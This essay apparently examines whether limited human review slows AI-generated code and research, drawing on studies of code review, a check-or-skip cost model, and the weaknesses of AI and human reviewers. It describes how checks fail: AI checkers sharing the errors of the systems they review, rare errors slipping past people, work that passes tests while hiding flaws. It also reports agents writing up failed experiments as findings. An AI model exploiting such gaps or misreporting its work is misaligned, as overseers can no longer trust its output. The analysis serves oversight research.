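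The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier pull requests, declined slightly, and the share that were merged drifted down from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than after merging other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so developers were busier in general after AI-written changes and did not have to repair more.

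The reviews that disappeared may have had little effect. If a reviewer would have approved a change without comment, dropping the review does no measurable harm. The company also kept its most careful human reviewing, since the absolute number of reviews with comments went up, and the AI reviewers may have caught many of the mistakes that people used to catch.

I would be wrong to treat reverts as a test of this reading, however.

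People revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and those who have read less of the code are less likely to notice one. Each developer opened about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell only because total pull requests grew 1.8 times. The checks for follow-up repairs covered at most the next fourteen days. Automatic approval came so late that the study could include only its earliest effects.

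Bug fixes grew faster than new features, which may be a sign of lower quality. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times and feature pull requests 2.1 times, so developers went from about five fixes for every ten features before the mandate to about six afterwards. He and colleagues can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects, which would be a benefit of cheap AI labour, or new ones that AI had introduced. They also warn that AI tools give pull requests more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to count. They interpret their findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they could have missed defects, incidents and code that is harder to maintain.

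Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports at firms that put more labour into review, and He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that were reverted at a company that bypassed it. Since opposite approaches produced similar results, a flat rate of visible faults can't establish that review was dispensable. The company that bypassed review may have been accumulating slow damage, but it got no early signal that would have made it stop. A limit that depends on firms experiencing the harm would therefore not have held there.

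### What reviewers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of developers there in July and August 2026 and used 2,590 responses. They asked 322 of these respondents how reviewing had changed. Of those, 71% agreed that they now paid more attention to higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. A smaller majority, 56%, agreed that they spent more effort checking whether a change addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

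Some interviewees welcomed this, because AI tools had cleared away small errors and left them free to think about design. Others described a heavier burden, with authors submitting more and larger changes and sometimes taking little responsibility for code that an AI system had written. Reviewers got tired and then reviewed superficially or not at all.

Using AI for review wasn't associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only weak evidence against the idea that firms can simply buy more checking capacity, because the developers who were struggling most may have been the most likely to try an AI reviewer, which would hide a real benefit. The developers rated other measures as most helpful, including management support for review and asking authors to do more checking before they submit. Newman and colleagues recommend, for instance, that authors work through an AI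 review first. This lowers κ, the human effort each item takes once it reaches someone else, without adding reviewers.

Half of the respondents said that code review had become less valuable for learning new ways of coding, and 28% disagreed. This supports Gan's prediction that firms which give beginners' work to AI will train fewer future reviewers, but it does not test it. The answers are opinions about one way of learning at one company, and only about one in eleven of the developers the researchers contacted gave usable answers.

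### Why firms responded differently

Volume probably explains most of the difference in how the firms responded. In Chen and Stratton's sample, pull requests rose by about a third, and firms could cover that by moving people from coding to review. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. An average firm may be earlier on the same path, and its code may start to bypass its reviewers once it can't move any more people to review. However, only one company has been measured at that later stage, and its circumstances favoured a bypass.

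One of these was the company's target, which was the number of merged pull requests. A change waiting for review didn't count until someone merged it, so managers who pressed for a higher number were also pressing for quicker approval, whether they meant to or not. He and colleagues tested whether engineers had padded the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces and found that they hadn't, and that pull requests had become larger. But nobody's target included how many changes a person had understood, so the company's measure of success reflected the extra output and not the loss of review.

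At the same company, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Newer projects also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not explain the difference. Still, a firm that relies on old code may never see its developers' output rise as much as this company's did.

One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages that AI-written changes had caused at their company. The company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. This is how a self-enforcing limit should work. The firm bore the harm, knew the cause, and tightened its checks without waiting for a regulator. But this is a single account, and the company in the other study, which saw no comparable damage, loosened its checks.

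Some organisations decide in advance whether people will review code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which says that people must not review code. Guidelines at Debian, the volunteer project that maintains a version of the Linux operating system, and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, require a human to review every pull request. Newman and colleagues attribute this requirement to security concerns and the need for a responsible person. All of these organisations can use the same tools, so the choice depends on how serious each thinks a mistake would be and who would be responsible for it.

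### How far this carries over to AI research

AI developers write a lot of ordinary code, so the comparison applies directly to that part of their work. It suggests that their code will wait for review while volume grows modestly, but that waiting will become harder to sustain as volume multiplies. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, already well beyond the tripling at the company that bypassed its reviewers. That company went from long review queues to automatic approval in less than a year. Its own target was enough to prompt the change, and He and colleagues mention no pressure from competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a developer cannot use what it cannot verify.

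The weak demand for extra software has no clear equivalent in AI research. A commercial firm must find customers for each new app, and most new apps found few. An AI developer uses its own output, so a training method that improves the next model is useful to it even if no one else wants more software. The gain from skipping review may therefore be larger for an AI developer than for the firms in these studies. But an AI developer's experiments also wait for chips, so faster code approval may save it less time than it would save a firm that only has to ship the code.

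Research results may also go unchecked without appearing in these records, because a conclusion drawn from an experiment often never becomes a pull request. If an agent reports that a method works, the team can plan its next month around the report without any reviewer having to approve it. The share of AI research that nobody checks could therefore be much higher than the share of code that nobody checks.

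Errors in commercial software also tend to be easy to notice, because a program crashes or a customer complains, and engineers can usually undo the change within hours. In AI development, a flawed evaluation can keep producing plausible numbers, and the computing power used in a training run cannot be recovered. Flat revert rates at a business-software company are therefore poor evidence that an AI developer could safely skip the same checks. They are better evidence of how a developer might behave when its errors surface only after its deadlines.

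## When skipping the check pays the developer

A developer that has a finished result from an agent can use it as it stands, check it first, or drop it. Which of these pays best depends on four quantities. The result is right with probability p. A right result is worth V to the developer, and a wrong one costs it D if it uses the result anyway. Checking costs c. Suppose for now that the check is perfect, so it catches every wrong result and passes every right one. On average, the developer then gains

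- pV − (1 − p)D if it uses the work unchecked
- pV − c if it checks first
- 0 if it drops the work

The developer uses right results whether or not it has checked them, so pV cancels when it compares checking with skipping. What remains is the cost of the check, c, against the average loss from going without one, (1 − p)D. Skipping wins when

p > 1 − c/D

Unchecked work is worth less than no work at all only when (1 − p)D exceeds pV, which means

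D/V > p/(1 − p)

If nine results in ten are right, using them all unchecked loses money only if a wrong one costs the developer more than nine times what a right one earns. If 98 in 100 are right, a wrong one must cost more than 49 times what a right one earns. The claim that developers cannot use what they cannot verify depends on wrong results doing harm on this scale.

In the table, a right result is always worth 1,000.

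| Chance of being right (p) | Loss if wrong (D) | Cost of checking (c) | Gain if unchecked | Gain if checked | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 200 | 600 | 700 | Check |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 400 | 600 | 500 | Skip |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 200 | 800 | 750 | Skip |
| 0.90 | 20,000 | 400 | −1,100 | 500 | Check |
| 0.98 | 20,000 | 400 | 580 | 580 | Equal |

A backlog of reviews makes skipping a check more attractive. A check costs little more than the reviewers' pay when they have time to spare, but during a backlog the cost also includes the other reviews they could have done in that time and the delay to everything that depends on the result. With p at 0.9 and D at 3,000, the average loss from skipping is 300, so the developer checks when the cost of a check, c, is 200 and skips when the backlog raises it to 400. The shortage of reviewers, which is supposed to slow the developer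 down, instead leads it to proceed without a check.

Better AI has the same effect even without a queue. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and c stays at 200, the average loss from skipping falls to 150, so the check costs more than it saves. But this assumes that D, the loss from a mistake, stays the same, and developers tend to give better agents bigger jobs. If p rose to 0.98 while D grew from 3,000 to 10,000, the average loss would go back up to 200. Better AI therefore favours skipping only if mistakes become rarer faster than they become more expensive.

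When a mistake costs 20,000, the limit holds without anyone imposing it. At p = 0.9, the developer would keep checking until c reached 900. Above that, it would drop the work, because using it unchecked loses 1,100 on average. With c at 400, skipping the check is more profitable than checking only when p is above 0.98.

### What the developer doesn't know

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a share q of the wrong results, it saves q(1 − p)D, and the developer skips it when c is higher than that. With p = 0.9, D = 3,000 and c = 200, a check that catches a third of errors saves 100 but costs 200, so the developer skips it even with no queue. At D = 20,000 the same check saves about 667, but so many errors get past it that the developer still loses an average of 633 on each result and does better to drop the work. Poor checks therefore push developers to skip checking where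 mistakes do little damage and to hold back where they do a lot.

The developer also has to estimate p. Suppose it believes that p is 0.95 when the truth is 0.85. With D at 3,000 and c at 200, it expects skipping the check to leave it 50 better off per result, but skipping actually leaves it 250 worse off. Such a mistake can reinforce itself. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded review in fields such as patent examination, that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. If 15 of 100 results are wrong and reviewers check 20 of the 100 perfectly, they will find about three errors. A manager who counts only the errors found sees a rate of 3%, feels reassured, and may cut the checks again.

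A developer can avoid this by checking a random sample and extrapolating from it. The same 20 checks then suggest an error rate of about 15%, though a sample that small leaves wide uncertainty. Sampling takes a fraction of the work of full review, so a developer with a long queue can still estimate p. The estimate is only as good as the checks, and it will leave out any evaluation errors that nobody recognises.

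The value of p can also differ from one result to another. A developer that can tell which results are doubtful will check those and accept the rest unchecked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. One possible reason is that some systems give better signs of when they are likely to be wrong. If so, average accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a developer can safely skip.

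### Harm that falls on others

Let E be the harm that a wrong result does to people outside the company. Take p = 0.98, D = 3,000, c = 400 and E = 50,000. The developer gains 920 if it skips the check and 580 if it checks, so it is 340 better off skipping. But skipping also causes an average harm to other people of 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 per result, which leaves everyone together 660 worse off than if the developer had checked.

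When everyone's losses are counted, skipping the check makes sense only if p exceeds 1 − c/(D + E), here about 0.992. The developer starts skipping at about 0.867. Between those two values, skipping benefits the developer but is worse overall, and AI could improve for a long time without leaving that range. Making the developer pay for the harm, for instance through liability, would add E to its D and raise its threshold to 0.992.

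A similar split can occur inside a company. Suppose a mistake costs the company 20,000 but the team that made it bears only a tenth of this, perhaps because the error surfaces after the team has moved on. The team gets full credit for a right result and bears the whole cost of checking. With p = 0.9 and c = 400, skipping the check is worth 700 to the team and checking is worth 500. The team skips, and the company loses 1,100 on average when it could have gained 500. The business-software company that tracked merged pull requests had given its engineers incentives of this kind. A high private cost is therefore not quite enough for the limit to hold by itself, because the people who decide whether to check must also bear that cost.

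It is hard to say how much of the harm from unchecked AI research falls on the developer. Wasted training runs and false leads hurt the developer itself. A flaw that remains in a released model can also harm its users and people who never chose to use it. The developer may then lose customers or face lawsuits, but these losses are usually smaller than the total harm.

### A model of cheap work and costly checks

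*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the fullest economic case that developers will go ahead unchecked. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The three business-school researchers use a model that compares two costs for every task in the economy.

The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it depends on people:

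cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is how long the world takes to reveal whether the work was right. A compiler exposes some programming errors in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn whether an investment was sound. Catalini and colleagues count this waiting time as a cost even if the inspection is short, because the person who signed off has to answer for the outcome until it is known.

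A firm will pay up to its verification budget to check a task. If the wage is 100, experience is 10 and the budget is 50, the firm can afford to check work whose outcome becomes clear within 5 units of time. If experience halves, the limit falls to 2.5. Catalini and colleagues, like Gan, expect experience to fall as AI takes over beginners' work. Hiring better experts may not help, because their higher wages can outweigh the time they save.

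Comparing the cost to automate with the wage, and the cost to verify with the budget, sorts tasks into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are cheaper than people | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| People are cheaper than agents | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As computing grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Nothing moves them to the left at the same speed, so the Runaway Risk Zone fills up. Catalini and colleagues write the resulting damage as

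X = (1 − τ)(1 − s) × L

L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it people can afford to verify, and τ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the work follows what people intended. The damage is (1 − τ)(1 − s)L. With τ at 0.9, s at 0.6 and 100 units of work, the damage is 4. If agents do ten times as much work and s falls to 0.24, the damage rises to 76, or 19 times as much.

Catalini and colleagues call this damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks sound when it arrives. In one of their examples, a program passes every functional test but contains a weakness that nobody sees until some event triggers it. The firm that deploys such work saves on wages and checking, while the wider economy carries much of the risk.

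They conclude that the amount of work people can verify limits the value AI delivers, but not how widely it is deployed. Slow checking therefore holds back the benefits without preventing the risks. People who think the limit enforces itself can cite the cap on value, while those who think it must be imposed can cite the lack of a cap on deployment.

### Whether firms use all the work that is cheap to produce

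The lack of a cap on deployment is an assumption. In the core of the model, agents do a task whenever they are cheaper than people, even if no one can afford to check the result. This contradicts the self-enforcing view. Under the decision rule, a firm should use work it can't afford to check only if it still gains on average.

Catalini and colleagues come closer to this choice in an extension, where a firm picks its verification budget to minimise the sum of its spending on checks and the part of the damage X that it has to pay for. The firm checks more if it has to pay for a larger share of the damage. It also checks more if it runs more agents, because it then has more to lose. It checks less if its agents follow instructions better, which agrees with the lesson that better AI favours skipping. But they hold the amount of agent work fixed. A firm free to cut that amount would do so once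 its own share of the damage outgrew its gains, and they leave the full treatment to a later version of the paper.

The cap on value is also partly an assumption of the model, in which work that people lack the resources to verify adds nothing to output, even if the agents are perfectly reliable. In the worked example, by contrast, unchecked work that was right nine times in ten was worth 600 on average. If unverified work were worth nothing to the firm using it, the firm would have no reason to pay for the computing. The two conclusions are consistent only if someone else mistakes worthless work for good work and pays for it, or if someone other than the firm bears the harm.

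A firm that sells its output can easily pass errors on to its customers. An AI developer that uses an agent's findings in its own research cannot. If the findings are wrong, its own next AI system will be worse than it expected. The model therefore fits the release of AI products better than the use of AI results inside a laboratory, unless the developer learns of its errors too late to connect them with the skipped check.

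In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, Catalini told Murray that unchecked work is "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes". Programmers use "technical debt" to describe shortcuts that make later work harder, normally for the firm that took them. If the comparison holds, much of the harm from skipping checks falls on the firm that skipped them, but only later.

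The paper's historical cases include harm to outsiders and harm to the developer itself. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading drained the American stock market of buyers within minutes, harming traders who had nothing to do with the programs. The property company Zillow carried the risk on its own balance sheet when its pricing algorithm overvalued the houses it was buying, and the business collapsed in 2021. Zillow had every financial reason to get its prices right, but the cost to the company ended the practice only after the losses had built up.

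Evidence on deployment is mixed. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, and attribute this to people being able to check them in seconds. If they are right, the difficulty of checking held back deployment of other products, at least for a while, and the assumption that cheap work always gets used was false in those years. A study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises, also suggests this. It found that 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

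Those firms evidently had not handed all their work to agents that could do it cheaply. They may have kept people involved because the agents were unreliable at the time, in which case they would loosen control as p rose. The company that bypassed its reviewers did loosen control as its output grew. Neither case shows what a firm would do with work that it knew it couldn't check and where errors would be ruinous. For ordinary stakes, though, the assumption seems to describe what firms do as volumes grow better than it describes how they started.

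### Using AI to check AI

A developer short of reviewers can also have an AI system do the checking. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, firms use whichever check is cheaper, and AI checking gets cheaper as computing grows. Tasks then appear to leave the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues warn that this confidence may be false, because an AI checker built like the system that did the work is likely to accept that system's mistakes. They model this as a penalty that makes agents drift further from what people intended, but they assume the penalty is large and don't estimate it.

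Shared mistakes can make AI review much less effective. Suppose that 10 results in 100 are wrong. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of errors, whatever their origin, leaves one. If half of the errors come from a misconception that the reviewer shares, it catches none of those five and 90% of the other five, so 5.5 errors remain on average. In both cases, every result is recorded as reviewed.

The developer may be happy with that. Suppose the AI check costs 5, V is 1,000 and D is 3,000 as before, and there are no false alarms. Even with the shared misconception, the developer gains 730 per result with the AI check, compared with 700 if a person checks perfectly for 200 and 600 if nobody checks. Adding a human check of the results that passed would cost about 191 and save 165, so the developer stops at the AI review.

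Whether AI review helps or harms people outside the firm depends on what it replaces. With E at 50,000, the errors that survive AI review cost them an average of 2,750 per result, compared with nothing under a perfect human check and 5,000 under no check. The warning about false confidence therefore applies most strongly where firms use AI to replace human reviewers who were doing their job.

The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that a person can't keep up with a machine that writes hundreds of lines in seconds, so human review at that volume turns into rubber-stamping. He thinks the only stable arrangement is for AI both to write and to review. If he is right about the rubber-stamping, an AI reviewer would be an improvement even with blind spots. But he gives no figures for how many errors the writing and reviewing systems have in common, and a stable arrangement could still keep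 missing the same errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges were poor at noticing what AI-written clinical notes had left out. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking more votes, but none made detection good enough to use. More votes don't help much if every vote misses the same thing. Developers checking research face a similar problem when a control experiment is missing.

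In a separate study by Biro and colleagues, physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients showed no such gap. They caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of factual errors. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the worked example overstates how well human review works by assuming a perfect human check. It also suggests that a person and an AI system may work better together than two checks of the same kind.

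### When errors become rare

The decision rule also treats the reviewer's catch rate as fixed while AI improves. Naito argues that the rate falls because people are bad at spotting rare things, so verifying very accurate output could become more expensive. He relies on a 2005 visual search experiment, in which people looked for a target among distractions.

That experiment simulated airport baggage screening. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when only 1% of bags contained one as when half did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have also found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

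Rarer errors still mean fewer missed errors at a given volume. If half of 1,000 bags hold a target and screeners miss a share x of them, they miss 500x targets. If only 10 of the bags hold a target and the miss rate quadruples, they miss 40x. The total then gets worse only if volume grows more than 12.5-fold. In Naito's example, volume outgrows a smaller improvement. If AI triples the applications to a regulator and better screening halves the rate of errors, harmful approvals rise by half.

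The value of each check declines even without any growth in volume. Suppose that AI improves from p = 0.90 to p = 0.98 while reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. With D at 3,000, the saving from a check falls from 240 to 30. If the catch rate had stayed at 80%, a check would still save 48. The prevalence effect therefore speeds up a decline that better AI would have caused anyway.

Careful checks may become more expensive at the same time. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. In a simplified version of the argument, a reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final result is right, and must expect to gain at least 10 for a careful check to be worth the effort. If one result in ten is wrong, checking raises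 the chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so a bonus of 100 is enough. If one in fifty is wrong, the bonus has to be 500, because approving everything unread already earns it 98% of the time.

Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who had the better of two AI systems spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those with the worse system stayed alert and improved. Inattention also seems to explain much of why people miss rare targets in visual search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of their misses to wandering attention.

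Reviewing code or an experiment differs from scanning a picture of a suitcase because the reviewer can run the code, ask for another test, or notice that a number is implausibly good. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also puts the rate of targets in screening well below 1%. AI research may be far from that condition, since agents still fail at many research tasks outright. The prevalence effect is therefore a warning about a future in which agents are very reliable, and nobody has shown how strongly it carries over to research.

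Studies closer to AI output suggest that the remaining errors may also be harder to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) found that stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but that people were worse at catching those that remained. Even untrained reviewers caught some of them, so human checks kept some value. If agents learn to avoid obvious mistakes before subtle ones, reviewers of AI research would see the same pattern.

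*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking what AI agents had done. Participants who saw a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A tool like this lowers c, which makes checking more attractive to the developer. The reviewers' added confidence may also lead the developer to overrate its checks.

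Adding reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the set, and pooling several judgements made the results worse. Majority voting helps when each person is usually right, but if each of three people independently misses a target 55% of the time, the majority misses it about 57% of the time.

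In one series of experiments, psychologists tested seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. A developer could copy this method by planting known errors in its agents' work and telling reviewers afterwards what they had missed. This would also let the developer estimate their catch rate. But reviewing planted errors takes time, and a developer with a long review queue has the least time to spare.

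## Which research results need a human check at all

A shortage of human reviewers can slow only the work that needs them. If a program can verify a result, a developer can accept ten thousand such results as easily as ten. The table sorts AI research by what is needed to check the results.

| What settles the matter | Examples | What runs short as output grows |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic test | Whether training code runs faster and still works; whether a proof is valid | Very little, once someone has built the test |
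| A costly experiment | Whether a method that helps a small model also helps a large one | Computing power |
| Expert judgement | Whether a question matters; whether the evidence supports the conclusion; whether a model is safe | The time of people who know the subject |

One project can need all of these checks. An agent may write faster training code to try an idea. A test can confirm the code, but only a large run can confirm the idea, and only a researcher can judge whether the question behind it is worth asking.

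### Results that a test can settle

Anthropic tests every new model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and that real training runs would speed up less.

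Confirming a 52-fold speed-up takes no more human time than confirming a threefold one, because someone only has to run the code, time it and run the checks. People had already done their part by writing the checks, so more reviewers would not have made this research any faster. But the checks cover only what their writers thought of, so a rewrite that saved time by dropping a safeguard they never tested would pass.

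Mathematics has the strictest automatic test, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its model wrote a Lean proof for each of the ten. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. But only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

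OpenAI published the rest with a warning that some might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also corrected fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said an internal audit found the errors, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but a later Infobae article credits outside experts. The seventeen manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum for the share with errors because few people had read much of it by then.

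Formal checking need not take long. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A company that can check its output by machine may still release it before the check is finished. OpenAI saved time this way but left the checking to other mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

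Even when a proof is valid, people still have to judge whether the result is new or important and confirm that the formal statement in Lean means what the authors claim. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he worries about the majority that Lean has not checked.

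### Results that need an experiment

The Claude agents that closed 97% of a performance gap, against 23% for two researchers, were working on a problem that their designers had picked because a number could measure success. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the set-up. A small, weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those imperfect labels. The score is

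gap recovered = (score of the strong model − score of the weak model) / (ceiling − score of the weak model)

where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 and the ceiling were 80, a gap recovered of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6, and 0.97 would mean 79.4.

Human checking was not the slow step when nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. The agents sent their predictions to a server that scored them against the correct answers. The models the agents trained were tiny by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than coming up with methods themselves would have.

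To test whether the methods would work elsewhere, Wen and colleagues took two that the agents had developed on chat data and applied them, without redesigning them, to mathematics and coding data. The best method worked on both, and the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. That method had scored 0.78 in the original study, so its failure doesn't show that the best method would also have failed. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the model's preferences was too crude.

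The developer probably could not have predicted this by reading the agents' code more carefully. It had to run the experiment at scale, and if it has many such methods to try, a shortage of chips will limit it before a shortage of people to read the code does. Human review capacity matters here mainly for choosing which methods to run at scale.

### Results that need an expert

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no score. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables receives data unlike the data it can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six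 days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to patch the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started from sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but gave them up after trying them on small or artificial datasets, then wrote up the failures as findings. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6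 Sol ended in much the same way.

Under the decision rule, work of this quality is worth so little that a developer does better to check it or drop it than to build on it unchecked. So for now, the limit holds for open-ended research without anyone having to impose it.

Checking this work is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because grading took days, even for experts who had spent months on the same questions. A paper that takes an agent six days to write can therefore occupy a specialist for a good part of that time, and a developer can run many agents at once. Quicker reviews are less reliable. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

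AI reviewers may eventually take over checking from the experts. The agents could ask a separate copy of the model to referee their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders did later. If such a referee could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents against its verdicts, and open-ended research would become work that a test can score. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the referee can recognize good research or just rejects everything. The agents also made poor use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats and giving too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had reviewed their early drafts favorably.

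Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They raise a more important uncertainty too, which is that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended questions and how much on raising scores on predefined metrics. If it is mostly the latter, scarce expert judgement will do little to slow those companies.

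### Why scarce reviewers may hold back safety work most

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will speed up capability research, which makes AI systems more able, much more than alignment research, which tries to make them behave as people intend. Capability research has clear scores, such as the share of problems a model solves in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best models solved about 20% when it came out in 2024, and several solved more than 85% by early 2026. Agents can test changes against such a score without waiting for a person. Alignment researchers study whether a model deceives people, seeks power or accepts correction, which is hard to define, let alone score. Some of their questions are conceptual, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

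Lermen also estimates how much there would be to read. Ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens (pieces of words) a second, would generate nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 90 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. The comparison overstates the problem for work that a test can settle, because nobody needs to read the failed attempts behind a faster program that passes its checks. It fits alignment research better, since how an agent reached a conclusion about safety may matter as much as the conclusion.

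Suppose a cautious developer uses only results that tests or reviewers have checked. In this invented example, its agents produce 100 capability results and 100 safety results a week. Tests can settle 70 of the capability results and 20 of the safety results, and reviewers can check 40 of the rest.

| Results a week | Where the reviewers work | Capability results used | Safety results used |
|---|---|---|---|
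| 100 of each | Half on each | 90 | 40 |
| 1,000 of each | Half on each | 720 | 220 |
| 1,000 of each | All on safety | 700 | 240 |

When output grows tenfold, the developer uses eight times as many capability results but only five and a half times as many safety results. Moving every reviewer to safety hardly helps, because 40 checks are few compared with the hundreds that tests perform. If no test could settle any safety result, the developer could use only as many safety results as people can check, no matter how many agents it ran.

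This is a problem for anyone who expects the self-enforcing limit to make AI safer. A developer that refuses to use results it can't verify would slow its safety research more than its capability research. If it accepted safety results unchecked, its safety research would appear to keep pace, but it would not know which of its safeguards worked. It also can't just hand the checking to an AI overseer, because, as Lermen points out, a trustworthy overseer is one of the things alignment research is still trying to produce.

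Kirgis and colleagues' experiment isn't evidence of this imbalance, because both of its questions, controlling personas and detecting unfamiliar data, are closer to safety than to capability. Agents might have done just as badly on an open-ended question about making models more capable.

### Scores that mislead

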